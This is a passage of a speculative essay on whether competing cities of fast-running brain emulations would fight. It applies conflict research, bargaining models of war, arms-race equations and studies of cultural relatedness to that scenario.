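Research on mobile phones covers more cases than the history of hotlines, and the results are mixed. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) found in *Technology and Collective Action* that phone coverage in Africa raised the probability of violent conflict, and they argued that phones help groups organize. In *Mobile phone coverage and violent conflict*, Ackermann, Awaworyi Churchill and Smyth studied 32 African countries from 2008 to 2018, divided into squares 55 kilometres across. The average chance of a conflict event in a square in any month was 0.39%, and coverage raised the chance in the following month by 0.28 percentage points, a large relative increase in a rare event.

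In Iraq, by contrast, better phone coverage reduced insurgent violence. Shapiro and Weidmann found this in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* by comparing the growth of the network between 2004 and 2009 with records of attacks. Phones can help rebels coordinate, but they also let residents inform on them and governments intercept their calls. *Did 3G Make Afghan Insurgents Fight More Effectively?* (2025) still describes the findings of such studies as mixed.

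These studies cover rebels, militias and other armed groups, so they provide little evidence about war between city-states and are more relevant to unrest inside a city. Emulations that resisted deletion could organize within a few calendar minutes, but a government with access to the hardware could watch them do it. The Iraqi result seems closer to that situation, unless the rebels include the people who run the surveillance.

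### From flash crash to flash war

On 6 May 2010, American shares lost almost a trillion dollars in market value and then rebounded, all in less than half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarizes the official explanation, which is that one very large order in futures contracts on a share index, followed by selling from high-frequency trading programs, set off the fall. Each program reacted to price changes that the others had helped to cause.

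*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same reasoning to automated defence systems. An error in one country's system could start a "flash war", in which attacks and counter-attacks follow too quickly for humans to intervene. The market soon recovered from the crash, but the damage from a war might be permanent.

The argument depends on how much faster the machines are than the people supervising them. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), competition pushes traders to use programs that act much faster than their human overseers can. Kilo-ems would close part of this gap, because they would experience the 2010 crash as lasting up to three weeks, plenty of time to switch off a faulty program. But a simple program that reacts in a microsecond would still be far too fast for them, since they would experience that microsecond as a thousandth of a second.

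A flash war also requires weapons that do their damage before anyone can call them off. Kilo-ems could intervene in an exchange of drones or missiles if someone could still recall or destroy the weapons in flight. An exchange of software attacks could be over before anyone noticed. A flash war among emulations is therefore most plausible as a series of automated thefts and erasures, and the chance to steal computing power would give each city a reason to let its programs strike without approval.

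Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre points out that war has no equivalent, and he doesn't know how anyone would enforce a speed limit on it. If most traffic between two emulated cities passed through a few cables, a treaty might slow attacks by requiring equipment that held every message for one calendar second. Kilo-em guards would then have about 17 subjective minutes to inspect the traffic and block an attack. The delay would be a serious nuisance for trade and diplomacy, and it wouldn't stop malware that an enemy had already planted inside the city.

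### When one side thinks faster

So far, both sides have thought at the same speed. If one side thinks faster, it gains an advantage in almost everything except physical movement. While human ministers talked for two days, a kilo-em government would have about five and a half subjective years to plan. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) expects autonomous weapons to have a similar advantage over weapons under human control, but also says that automation could sometimes give leaders more time.

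In Fearon's model, a military advantage does not cause war if both sides know about it, because the weaker side can accept worse terms. But the slower side would struggle to keep its estimates up to date. If human analysts took a month to study a kilo-em army, they would be describing the army as it was about 80 years earlier in the ems' subjective time. Much of its physical equipment would be the same, since factories don't speed up with thought, but its plans and software could be entirely different.

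Keeping promises would be difficult too. If a kilo-em city held elections every four subjective years, its human neighbours could face a new government every 35 hours. Human negotiators could sign a treaty with one administration and find another in office after two nights' sleep. To the ems, each night would last about 11 months, and an impatient government might take the silence for a refusal.

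Emulations could reduce these problems by changing speed. A city could slow its ambassador to human speed so that the same person could conduct the talks from start to finish, although the ambassador's government would change many times in the meantime. Humans could instead hire kilo-ems to negotiate for them, but would have to trust representatives who might do months of work between instructions.

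A slower side that could not find trustworthy representatives might hand its defences to software. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how America should respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Automating in response would raise the risk of a flash war, though it seems the obvious answer. The alternative is to rely on weapons that do not have to act faster than the enemy. A human submarine crew with orders to retaliate could threaten a kilo-em city almost as well as an emulated crew could, because the city can't move its hardware out of the way. This works only if the faster side cannot take over the submarine's computers or communications.

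Cities of emulations could also differ in speed, and they would have strong reasons to make their leaders faster. Hanson expects speeds to cluster at levels roughly eight times apart, so a leader one level above the kilo-ems would have about eight days to think for every day a kilo-em has. Even much faster leaders would be cheap for a large city, since running 100 of them at a million times human speed would cost about as much as running 100,000 kilo-ems.

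But the faster the leaders thought, the longer messages between them would seem to take. At a million times human speed, sending a message to a city 10,000 kilometres away and getting a reply would take more than a subjective day, close to the pace of the old telegraph. A resident ambassador running at the same speed could talk to the other government without delay, but would wait more than a subjective day for instructions from home. In a fast-moving software attack, the ambassador might have to decide alone whether to offer a ceasefire.

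## Whether minds that resemble one another fight less

Leaders who had to wait for each other's messages might still avoid war if they understood each other well enough. In Hanson's scenario, they might even be copies of the same person. Each of the about 1,000 dominant clans could have members in every large city, so the office workers and soldiers in different cities would be mostly copies of the same people.

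Competition would make the cities more alike. Hanson expects the emulated economy to eliminate unproductive practices faster than ours does. Oesterheld lists values that competition would select for, such as being willing to make short-lived copies and being content with little leisure. He adds that productive people tend to be smart, and that smart people tend to be patient, law-abiding and in favour of trading with foreigners. He treats these arguments as weak evidence that should shift probabilities by single percentage points at most.

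Resemblance could mean that two cities want the same things, that they can predict each other, or that their people are loyal to one another, and these affect war differently. Cities full of the same people, with the same values and under the same pressures, could therefore still have reasons to fight. Oesterheld quotes Hanson's prediction that emulations would value patriotism more than we do, and two patriotic cities would each want their own side to win even though they share that value.

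### Wanting the same things

Suppose that two equally strong cities dispute a power station and a tract of land, and that each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting, whoever won. The power station makes up 80% of the stake's value to city A, and the land makes up 80% of its value to city B. If each takes what it prefers, each gets 0.8. Even if both were 90% sure of winning a war, neither would expect more than 0.8 from fighting.

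Now suppose that both put 80% of the value on the power station. Whatever one gains, the other loses, and an even split gives each 0.5. If both are more than 60% sure of winning, both would rather fight than accept the split. This war still requires a mistake about the odds, so identical tastes alone don't cause it, but they mean that a much smaller mistake is enough.

The economists Spolaore and Wacziarg (2013), in *War and Relatedness*, imagine two people in a room with a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich. The more alike their tastes, the more likely they are to want the same sandwich. If they share a television instead, similar tastes help, because they can agree on what to watch. A sandwich is a *rival good*, which only one of them can enjoy, while the choice of programme is more like a *public good*, which everyone shares.

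In the model, one state holds a prize and another may challenge it. Prizes come in two types, and each state prefers one of them. Say a prize is worth 100 to a state that prefers its type and 60 to a state that doesn't, each side has an even chance of winning, and war costs each side 40. A state that prefers the prize expects 50 − 40 = 10 from fighting, so it fights. A state that doesn't expects 30 − 40 = −10, so it gives way. War happens only when both states prefer the prize. If each prize is equally likely to be of either type, states with identical tastes fight over half of the prizes, and states with unrelated tastes fight over a quarter. The basic model leaves out bargaining, though an appendix adds it.

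Emulated cities would compete mainly for things that two cities can't both use, such as electricity, cooling water, computer factories and land near existing hardware. Human states already fight over energy. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner report in *Asymmetric oil* that conflict between neighbouring countries is three to four times as likely when only one has oil, and that oil is near their border, as when neither has any. Two neighbouring cities would be in a similar position if one had spare power and the other was short of it, however alike their residents were.

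Convergence would help more in disputes about common rules, such as whether anyone may copy a mind without its consent. *The Political Economy of Heterogeneity and Conflict* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2017) predicts that dissimilar groups will fight more over public goods. Such disputes arise more often inside a state, where everyone lives under the same laws, so shared values might do more to prevent civil war than war between cities.

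### The human record

Spolaore and Wacziarg tested their idea on 13,175 pairs of countries between 1816 and 2001. They measured relatedness by genetic distance, using genes that have no bearing on behaviour but reflect how long ago two populations separated. They assumed that peoples who separated recently have inherited more similar tastes and customs.

About 5.6% of the pairs of countries had at least one militarized conflict, and 275 pairs fought a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths. Nearly 54% of those 275 pairs were in the most closely related quarter of all pairs, and only ten were in the most distant quarter.

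Neighbouring populations are often closely related, so much of this could be due to geography. Spolaore and Wacziarg controlled for eight geographic measures, including distance, common borders, access to the same sea, and whether a country is an island or landlocked. Past conquests could also have mixed populations, so they repeated the analysis using populations as they were in 1500 to predict modern genetic distances. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in genetic distance changed the probability of conflict.

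| Pairs and method | Change in the probability of conflict |
|---|---|
| All pairs, no controls | −69% |
| All pairs, with controls for geography and colonial ties | −24% |
| The same, using populations in 1500 | −37% |
| Only pairs without a common border | −27% |
| Only pairs within Europe | −38% |
| Year-by-year data for 1953–2000, with more controls | −7% |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size varies. Controlling for geography removed about two-thirds of the original effect, and some of what remains may still be due to contact. A mountain range or desert can separate two peoples for thousands of years and also separate their armies, which a measure of distance in kilometres would miss. The effect also seemed to reverse for countries that share a border, though Spolaore and Wacziarg warn against reading much into so few cases. That exception could matter for emulations,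 because hackers can reach any connected city as if it were a neighbour.

Among pairs that fought, those more closely related did not have more intense conflicts or significantly more casualties.

In the published version of the study, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2016) add that rulers have more reason to conquer populations similar to their own, because the two populations will disagree less about how to run the enlarged state. This motive would be weaker among emulations, since a conqueror could erase the residents and load its own emulations. A ruler who wanted to keep the residents and their skills would still find a city of familiar clans easier to absorb, but the same familiarity would also make a voluntary merger easier.

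The political scientists Gartzke and Gleditsch reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Identity and Conflict* (2006), a response to Samuel Huntington's thesis that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations. States from different civilizations made up 84% of all possible pairs but only about 63% of the disputes in their data. In any given year, a pair from the same civilization had a 1.21% chance of a dispute, compared with 0.40% for a mixed pair.

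They then looked at language, ethnicity and religion separately, using about 470,000 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1950 to 2001. With controls for distance, trade, democracy and power, a shared main language raised the odds of a new dispute by about half and a shared main ethnic group by more than a third. A shared religion lowered the odds by about a third, but the effect varied by religion. Two Christian states were less likely to clash than a mixed pair, while two Buddhist states had about 2.5 times the odds of a mixed pair.

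Gartzke and Gleditsch think similar states may compete for the same legitimacy. The governments in Beijing and Taipei have both claimed to be the true China, and several Arab states have claimed to speak for the Arab world. Two emulated cities dominated by the same clan could have a similar quarrel, with each claiming to be the clan's proper home or to have stayed true to the person its members all remember being.

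States that voted alike at the United Nations had fewer disputes, and once Gartzke and Gleditsch controlled for voting similarity, the calming effect of shared Christianity disappeared. Agreement on policy seems to have mattered more for peace than a common background. This is a reason not to assume that a common origin would make emulated cities agree.

The two studies differ on which resemblances matter. Spolaore and Wacziarg found more conflict between countries with similar religions and no separate effect of language, roughly the opposite of what Gartzke and Gleditsch found. The studies cover different periods and measure culture differently, but both use records from the Correlates of War project, so they are not fully independent. The effects may also change over time. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) question the assumption that similar political systems affect conflict the same way in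 every period.

These results are good evidence that resemblance does not reliably bring peace, but much weaker evidence that convergence would make emulated cities more warlike. In Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, human populations with different tastes fight less because they may want different land. Emulations would compete for electricity and computers whatever their culture. Further convergence could therefore add little to their rivalry, and it could still bring any benefits that come from understanding or loyalty.

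### Knowing how the other side thinks

A government that employs copies of a rival leader can ask them how they would respond to an offer. This could prevent wars that start because one side misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

Suppose A and B are disputing a stake worth 1, and A would win a war with probability 0.6 and lose 0.1 by fighting. B would lose either 0.05 or 0.3, depending on how much its leader minds the destruction, and A thinks the two equally likely. If A demands 0.65 of the stake, B will agree either way. If A demands 0.9, B will agree only if its loss would be 0.3. If its loss would be 0.05, they fight, and A can expect 0.5. The larger demand is worth 0.7 to A on average, so A makes it, and half the time there is a war. A copy of B's leader could tell A the largest demand B would accept, which would let A avoid the war.

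A copy of a leader would know the leader's temperament but not what the leader had learned since they separated, so it could not reveal a new weapon. A leader who had since spent a subjective century in office might also have changed a great deal. Attackers could use the copy to work out which lies the leader would believe. Using a copy to predict a leader therefore helps most when the uncertainty is about the leader's character and both sides want a settlement.

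### Clans with members on both sides

Loyalty between cities would come mainly from clans. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins. Clans would invest together, share legal liability, act together in politics, and avoid situations in which members argued or competed. A war between cities would force members of the same clan to fight each other.

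Suppose that a war would, on average, transfer 0.3 of a disputed stake from city B to city A, and that each city would lose 0.1 from the fighting. A would then gain 0.2 and B would lose 0.4. A clan with an equal share of both cities would lose overall, so it would oppose the war. Its members in A would still oppose it as long as they gave their relatives in B more than half as much weight as themselves. But a clan whose share of A was more than twice its share of B would gain from the war, even if it cared about all its members equally.

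Clan members in a rival city would also serve as hostages, though not very good ones, because a clan that expected war could send the members' latest archives elsewhere and lose only their running copies and recent memories. The clan's buildings, hardware and investments would be harder to move. If clans are liable for their members, as Hanson expects, B could seize the property of any clan whose members in A helped to break a treaty, which would give clans a reason to restrain their members.

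A group that lives on both sides of a border can help contain a conflict. Gartzke and Gleditsch describe how the ethnic Albanian revolt in Macedonia stopped short of a major civil war, partly because Albania's government would not support the rebels and partly because Macedonia's government restrained its own hardliners.

More often, though, such groups seem to cause disputes. Gartzke and Gleditsch found that disputes were more likely between two states when the largest group in one was the second largest in the other. For a neighbouring pair of this kind during the Cold War, they estimate a yearly risk of 3.5%, compared with 0.9% for an otherwise similar mixed pair. The 3.5% combines the effects of language, religion and ethnicity, and the effect of ethnicity alone was close to zero. Many of the disputes were minor, and some were about fishing. Even so, this is probably the closest human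 parallel to a clan that governs one city and is out of power in another. If the second city mistreats the clan's members, the first has a motive to intervene and an army to do it with.

Emulated clans could easily end up in this position. If shifting coalitions of clans dominate city politics, as Hanson thinks they may, a coalition that lost power in one city might still govern another. He also expects the biggest clans to discriminate against less common ones. Rarer clans might gather in the few cities that treated them fairly, leaving those cities with few ties to the rest. The leading clans of neighbouring cities would have almost no members there to lose in a war.

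Clans whose members trust one another strongly may still treat outsiders unfairly. *Robin Hanson on Clans* (Kling, 2013) quotes Hanson as writing that people in most farming cultures trusted their clans but "felt little obligation to treat outsiders fairly". A world with 1,000 such clans could have many hostile groups, even if every clan had members in every city.

City governments would also have reasons to weaken clan ties. Hanson expects favouritism towards clan members to be a bigger problem than favouritism towards relatives is for us, and thinks emulations would need strong policies against it. A government preparing for war would have another reason, because its chief of security might be a copy of the enemy's. It could test the loyalty of its own copies, as Shulman suggests, or remove the clan from sensitive posts. Removing clans with members in the rival city would make the government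 more secure, but it would also silence the people most likely to oppose the war.

Clan loyalty might not survive a crisis. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*, Hanson predicts that emulations will identify less with their individual traits and more with a particular team. An emulation would share its daily life with teammates in its own city, but only an increasingly remote past with a distant copy. In Sambanis and Shayo's model, fighting can make people identify more with their own group, which makes further fighting more likely. Peace can also strengthen a common identity, which helps preserve it. If this applies to emulations, clans would restrain cities best when relations were already good. After the first deaths, copies might begin to think of themselves as citizens of A or B.

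Whether people are more loyal to their clan or their city may also depend on which one protects them. In premodern Europe, self-governing cities drew their members from many families and provided courts, defence and poor relief, while in China clans did more to organize cooperation. Emulations would have more reason to put their clan before their city if the clan insured them and paid for their retirement.

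### Cities that drift apart

All of this assumes that the cities stay alike. Hanson has since made cultural change one of his main subjects, and he was still discussing it in a 2026 conference talk, *Cultural Drift*. In an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says old people find that even their society's deepest values seem to have changed during their lives. Kilo-ems would live through such a lifetime, 80 subjective years, in about a month.

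Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean the movement of a society's norms away from those that help it survive. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that people can try out new gadgets or songs individually, but norms and status markers are hard to vary among people who live together, so better ones spread mainly when whole cultures succeed or fail. He thinks today's cultures drift faster, face less selection and are less varied than those of a few centuries ago.

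He expects digital minds to face much stronger selection, because wages near subsistence would leave badly adapted cultures exposed to poverty and war. Cheap communication and larger cities would push them towards a single world culture. But groups might handle the move from biological to digital life differently, which would create new variety. He sees no reason why the natural rate of drift would differ much from ours.

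This qualifies the convergence argument, because war is one of the forces that might make the cultures alike. If cities converge because the losers disappear, the similarity comes after the fighting. Hanson has written that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, where he suggests that capitalism could drive the cultural evolution of AIs or emulations strongly enough to end the drift. Bankruptcy would then remove some of the cultures that conquest would have removed in the past. But both kinds of competition favour cultures that survive and grow, which need not be peaceful.

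For war between cities, the important question is whether their norms drift in different directions. If two kilo-em cities start with identical norms and each independently replaces 1% of them every subjective year, they would share only about half after 35 subjective years, or about 13 calendar days. A treaty that relied on a shared understanding of honour or consent might be hard to interpret within a month.

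Contact would slow this down. If the cities adopted enough of each other's norms to remove 8% of their differences every subjective year, the differences would level off at about a fifth of all norms, or about half if contact removed only 2%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how the outcome depends on the amount of contact per subjective year. Faster minds would have less contact, because signals between distant cities would take more subjective time to arrive. The cities could still exchange books and recordings, but long conversations would be tedious.

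Emulations would have some remedies for growing apart that separated human societies lacked. Hanson expects them to visit copies of themselves or swap places with them. Cities could exchange large numbers of residents this way, as long as they trusted the visitors and didn't fear mind theft. Two cities that had grown apart could also revive copies archived before they did, who would remember the common culture but might find both modern cities strange.

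Cities that ran at different speeds would be harder to keep together. Hanson imagines slower or faster cultures as exotic places to visit. In one month, a kilo-em city would go through about 80 years of cultural change, while a city running eight times as fast would go through more than 650.

Human groups that grow apart might fight less if they come to want different things. Emulated cities that drifted apart, however, would still compete for the same electricity, cooling and computers. They would also lose some of their ability to predict each other, some of the loyalty between their clans and much of their agreement about common rules.

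## Rival city-states: rapid growth, shifting power and arms races

Emulated cities would compete for investors, residents, electricity and computers. This competition could keep governments peaceful, because a city that spends its output on weapons grows more slowly than one that invests it. It could also push them to arm, because a larger neighbour might conquer a city that fell behind.

Suppose two cities start at the same size. One invests as much as it can and doubles every three weeks. The other could do the same but spends a third of that money on weapons, so it grows two-thirds as fast and doubles every four and a half weeks. After nine weeks, the unarmed city is eight times its original size and the armed city is four times. The armed city has an arsenal worth one and a half times its starting economy, but the unarmed city could match it by putting all its investment into weapons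 for about six days.

Growing first and arming later is therefore safe only if the city gets about a week's warning or can hold out for a week without warning. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, proposes a measure of the delay in mobilizing present-day computing. It defines "compute mobilization latency" as the time between a government's decision to use the country's computers for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. An emulated city could load copies of soldiers almost at once, but it would still need days to build missiles.

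Emulations could leave a warlike city more easily than humans can. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson points out that they could travel over communication lines as files. But the government could cut the cables, and an emigrant would have to trust the receiving city not to steal the file. Emigration would also do little to weaken a ruler, who would keep the hardware and could fill it with copies of a few loyal workers. Investors would have more power than emigrants, because a city without new investment would soon be much smaller than its neighbours.

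European history gives little reason to expect this kind of competition to bring peace. Rulers in early modern Europe competed hard for money and people, and Charles Tilly estimated that the continent was at war in 90% of all years. Dincecco and Onorato (2014), who cite this estimate, tested whether military conflict helped European cities grow. In a later book, they argued that conflict strengthened states and drew people to the safety of cities.

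### Rules that cost growth

Some cities might restrict copying, forbid employers to delete copies, or ban risky changes to minds. As Shulman argues, these cities might have to drop such rules to keep up with less regulated rivals.

How soon they would have to act depends on how much the rules slow growth. If an unregulated city doubles every three weeks, a rule that cuts the growth rate by a tenth leaves a city half its rival's size after 30 weeks, and one that cuts it by half does so after six. The milder rule might last for much of an era that is over in a year or two, but the stricter one probably would not.

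Much of the pressure to deregulate comes from the fear of conquest, because a city that fell behind its rivals would not become poorer than it was before. A city with secure defences could keep a rule that slowed its growth, even if some investors went elsewhere, but a vulnerable city might have to drop the rule to stay independent.

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, similarly expects governments racing to build advanced AI to skimp on safety to improve their chances of winning. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent dangerous AI. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

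Rivals in such a race would not share what they learned about safety. Tomasik points out that they would not share discoveries that speed up the race either, so the overall effect of secrecy is unclear. Among emulations, secrecy could lead several cities to try the same harmful change to their workers' minds because none had reported that it failed.

A common minimum standard would remove the disadvantage, since every city would bear the same burden. Half a dozen cities could negotiate such a standard more easily than 200 states could, but each would need to be sure the others were not cheating.

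### When the slower city gains by striking first

A city whose rival is growing faster has a reason to fight before its position gets worse. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows when this reason is strong enough to rule out peace, even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

Suppose city B would win a war today with probability q, and this probability will later fall by Δ. Whoever wins, war permanently destroys a share D of whatever the cities are disputing. If B fights now, it can expect to get a share q(1 − D) of the original amount.

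If B waits, city A will be stronger and will be able to expect (1 − q + Δ)(1 − D) from a war. A will then accept no less than that, so the most B can keep is the rest, which comes to D + (q − Δ)(1 − D). This is less than B can expect from fighting now whenever

Δ(1 − D) > D.

B gains by fighting if the power it would otherwise lose is worth more, as a share of what survives the war, than what the war destroys. A would promise B a larger share to prevent the war, but nobody could make A keep that promise once A was strong.

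Now suppose that A and B start with equal economies, that A's doubles every three weeks and B's every four, and that each city's chance of winning a war is its share of their combined economy. B gains by fighting at the start only if the war would destroy less than the figure in the table's last column, which assumes that the shift in power stops at the week shown.

| Week | A's size | B's size | Ratio | B's chance of winning | B gains from an early war if it destroys less than |
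|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | – |
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 2 to 1 | 33% | 14% |
| 24 | 256 | 64 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 23% |
| 36 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 to 1 | 11% | 28% |

If war would destroy 20% of the stake, B has no reason to fight over a shift in power that ends after 12 weeks, but it does if the shift lasts 24. If B expects A to pull ahead forever, it does best to fight at the start, though it would still gain by starting a war as late as about week 19. By then A is three times as large and B has only a one-in-four chance of winning, so from that point B does better to accept whatever A offers.

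These dates assume that a side with twice its rival's economy is twice as likely to win. If it were four times as likely to win, B's chance would fall to 20% in 12 weeks instead of 24.

They also depend on how fast factories can copy themselves. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson puts the doubling time of factory capital at a few weeks to a few months, but *The industrial explosion* estimates that fully automated factories using current physical technology would take about a year to double. If A doubled every year and B grew three-quarters as fast, A would need four years to become twice as large as B, which is longer than Hanson expects the whole era to last. Preventive war would then be a serious danger only if the gap in growth rates were much wider.

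### What A could offer

The condition above gives no weight to the time before the shift, when A could let B have everything they are disputing. With 20% destruction and a 24-week shift, B expects 0.4 from fighting and at most 0.36 from the peace that follows the shift. B will therefore accept A's offer if the first 24 weeks make up more than about 6% of the value B places on the whole future.

Whether they do depends on who governs B. A kilo-em ruler would find the offer very attractive, because 24 weeks is 460 subjective years, longer than most careers. A clan with plans for the distant future might care much less about those weeks, and so might human owners, who would experience them as less than half a year. Growth also makes the offer less attractive, because there will be far more to divide in week 25 than in week one.

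A could make a better offer by giving B computers and factories, which would help B keep up as well as enrich it. A could also share whatever technology lets it double in three weeks. Once both cities grew at the same rate, B would have no decline to prevent. But A might refuse if it wanted the lead more than it feared a war.

B could protect itself without A's help by building remote weapons that would survive any attack. Its safety would then no longer depend on the size of its economy. B could also look for allies. Two cities of B's size would together match A until week 12, and the prospect of a third city profiting from the damage would discourage both sides from going to war.

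Bargaining can also be harder when the weaker side has to give up factories, because each one it surrenders puts the other side in a stronger position to demand more. Fearon showed that the weaker side may still concede gradually without a war, as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. Powell finds that a single concession can lead to war if it shifts the chance of winning by at least D/(1 − D), where D is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys 20%, that threshold is 25 percentage points. Losing the only plant that makes an essential chip might cause a shift that large.

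Powell treats first-strike advantages as a form of the same problem, because a city that negotiates today gives its rival the chance to strike first tomorrow, which is a sudden shift in power.

### Have shifts in power caused wars?

Some historical cases fit the theory. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and scholars who argue that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia's relative rise. He also quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who says that fast shifts in power are especially dangerous because the declining state has less time to build up its forces, find allies or come to terms with its rival.

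In 12 weeks, kilo-em diplomats could spend about 230 subjective years on two of those three remedies, looking for allies and negotiating with the rival. The third, building up forces, would still depend on how fast factories could work.

Cases chosen because they ended in violence can't show how often power shifts end in violence. The United States overtook Britain in the decades around 1900 without a war between them. Goldstein notes that some theories emphasize whether the rising power is content with the existing order, for example because it trades profitably with the declining power.

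*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that rising states sometimes start wars too. Germany and Japan were weaker but rising before the Second World War, and the models of Fearon and Powell imply that such states should wait until they are stronger. A rising emulated city might attack sooner if its growth depended on electricity or cooling water that a rival could cut off, or if it expected a declining rival to attack first.

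### Richardson's arms race

Cities that decided not to fight yet would probably still arm. The best-known model of an arms race is the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who turned to the study of war after serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Let M be the size of A's arsenal and N the size of B's. Richardson's equations describe how fast each one changes:

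dM/dt = kN − mM + g

dN/dt = jM − nN + h

The terms dM/dt and dN/dt are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The numbers k and j measure how strongly each city reacts to the other's weapons. The numbers m and n measure restraint, which grows as a city's own arsenal becomes more expensive to maintain. The terms g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would lead a city to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

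The race settles down if the product of the two cities' restraint rates, mn, is greater than the product of their reaction rates, jk. Suppose both cities have a reaction rate of 0.3 per week, a restraint rate of 0.4 per week and a grievance of 1 unit per week. Each arsenal then levels off at 10 units, where restraint removes 4 units a week while reaction adds 3 and grievance adds 1. If the restraint rate falls to 0.2 in both cities, both arsenals grow without limit.

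Richardson fitted his model to the spending of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913. The fit was very close, but a few years of one arms race are a weak test. In his equations, governments also react mechanically to existing weapons and never plan ahead, which seems a poor description of leaders with subjective centuries to think.

Faster factories could make the race unstable by strengthening each city's reaction to its rival while weakening its restraint. A city whose factories copy themselves can answer a rival's build-up faster, and its growing economy makes any given arsenal easier to afford. If reaction and restraint both became ten times faster instead, both sides of the stability condition would rise a hundredfold, and a stable race would stay stable and reach its balance sooner.

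Growth also helps, because the economy may outgrow the weapons. An economy that doubles every three weeks grows at a continuous rate of about 23% a week. With a reaction of 0.3 and a restraint of 0.2, the arsenals would eventually grow at only about 10% a week, so they would become a smaller burden on the economy even as they got larger.

If the economy slowed to one doubling every 15 weeks, or about 4.6% a week, the same arms race would take up more and more of each city's resources. Military spending might therefore become crushing only when rapid growth ended, for example because the cities ran short of land or cooling, and by then their arsenals would already be enormous.

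Unequal growth makes an arms race harder for the slower-growing city. If A is four times as large as B and spends 10% of its output on weapons, B must spend 40% of its own to match it. That leaves B less to invest, so B falls further behind and has even more reason to fight early.

A long arms race can also make war attractive to equally strong cities. Powell describes how a state may prefer fighting if it would lose more by deterring its rival forever than by trying to eliminate it. Suppose two equal cities each spend a third of their output on defence, leaving each with a third of their combined output for other uses. A city that fights has an even chance of taking everything and no longer needing weapons. If the war destroys 20% of the combined output, fighting is worth 0.4 of that output on average, more than the third the city has now.

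In this example, war becomes the better choice once arms take a larger share of output than war would permanently destroy. An emulated economy that could rebuild within weeks might reach that point with modest military spending. Both cities would rather agree to cut their spending below 20% of output, if each could be sure the other would comply.

### Evidence that arms races lead to war

In an early statistical study, the political scientist Michael Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71.

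Critics objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of enemies and counted each pair as a separate case. Paul Diehl (1983) counted differently and found that only about a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war, and that most wars did not follow such a build-up. Susan Sample (1997) re-examined the disagreement and concluded that build-ups made escalation more likely, although later work found a much weaker link among states with nuclear weapons.

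So arms races probably raise the risk of war, but by much less than Wallace's figures suggest. States also arm because they expect to fight, so it is hard to separate the effect of the weapons from that of the quarrel behind them. The apparent influence of nuclear weapons may matter most for emulated cities. A build-up seems less dangerous when neither side can hope to escape retaliation, and emulations could have that protection only if their remote weapons were safe from hackers.

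### Inventions that undo a deterrent

Rapid technical progress could make secure weapons vulnerable. Submarines, for example, deter an attack only while they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 it has made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States is planning twelve new missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last of them first deployed, the science would already be fifty years past the level expected when that submarine retires.

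Faster thought would not speed up sea trials or chemical reactions. Hanson also expects most growth in the early emulation era to come from adding workers and machines, and less from innovation. If he is right, the number of weapons would grow much faster than their designs would change. Rivals could estimate that number from a city's factories and power use, so nasty surprises would be less likely.

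Predictable growth is also safer because it gives a country that is behind less reason to attack. Pruet and colleagues compare gradual improvement in AI capabilities with sudden jumps. With gradual improvement, the weaker country would lose more by attacking than by letting its rival advance. If a jump could give the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker country might lose less by attacking early. They add that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it still has time to respond.

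Emulated cities could probably observe one another's factories, but not always one another's discoveries. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make important discoveries inside data centres, where outsiders could see almost nothing. An emulated city would consist largely of data centres, so its neighbours might fear a sudden jump even when growth was smooth. That fear alone would give them a reason to strike.

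Treaties have rarely stopped such inventions. Tomasik cites the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever prevented a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. Tomasik sees more promise in bans on whole classes of weapons, such as biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and he mentions a proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. Cities would find it easier to agree on limits to the number of missile factories each could have than on limits to their scientists' research.

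### Greek and Italian city-states

Historical city-states fought often. Democratic Athens attacked democratic Syracuse in 415 BC, and the merchant republics of Venice and Genoa fought four major wars between 1256 and 1381. Modern democracies have very rarely fought one another, but these earlier wars give some reason to doubt that emulated republics would be as peaceful with each other.

Gat (2005), in *The Democratic Peace Theory Reframed*, argues that there was no democratic peace among premodern city-states. He attributes this to the cities not being modern, whereas some scholars have tried to explain the Greek cases away by saying the cities were not democratic enough. He thinks the industrial revolution made every country that went through it far less warlike, whether or not it was a democracy.

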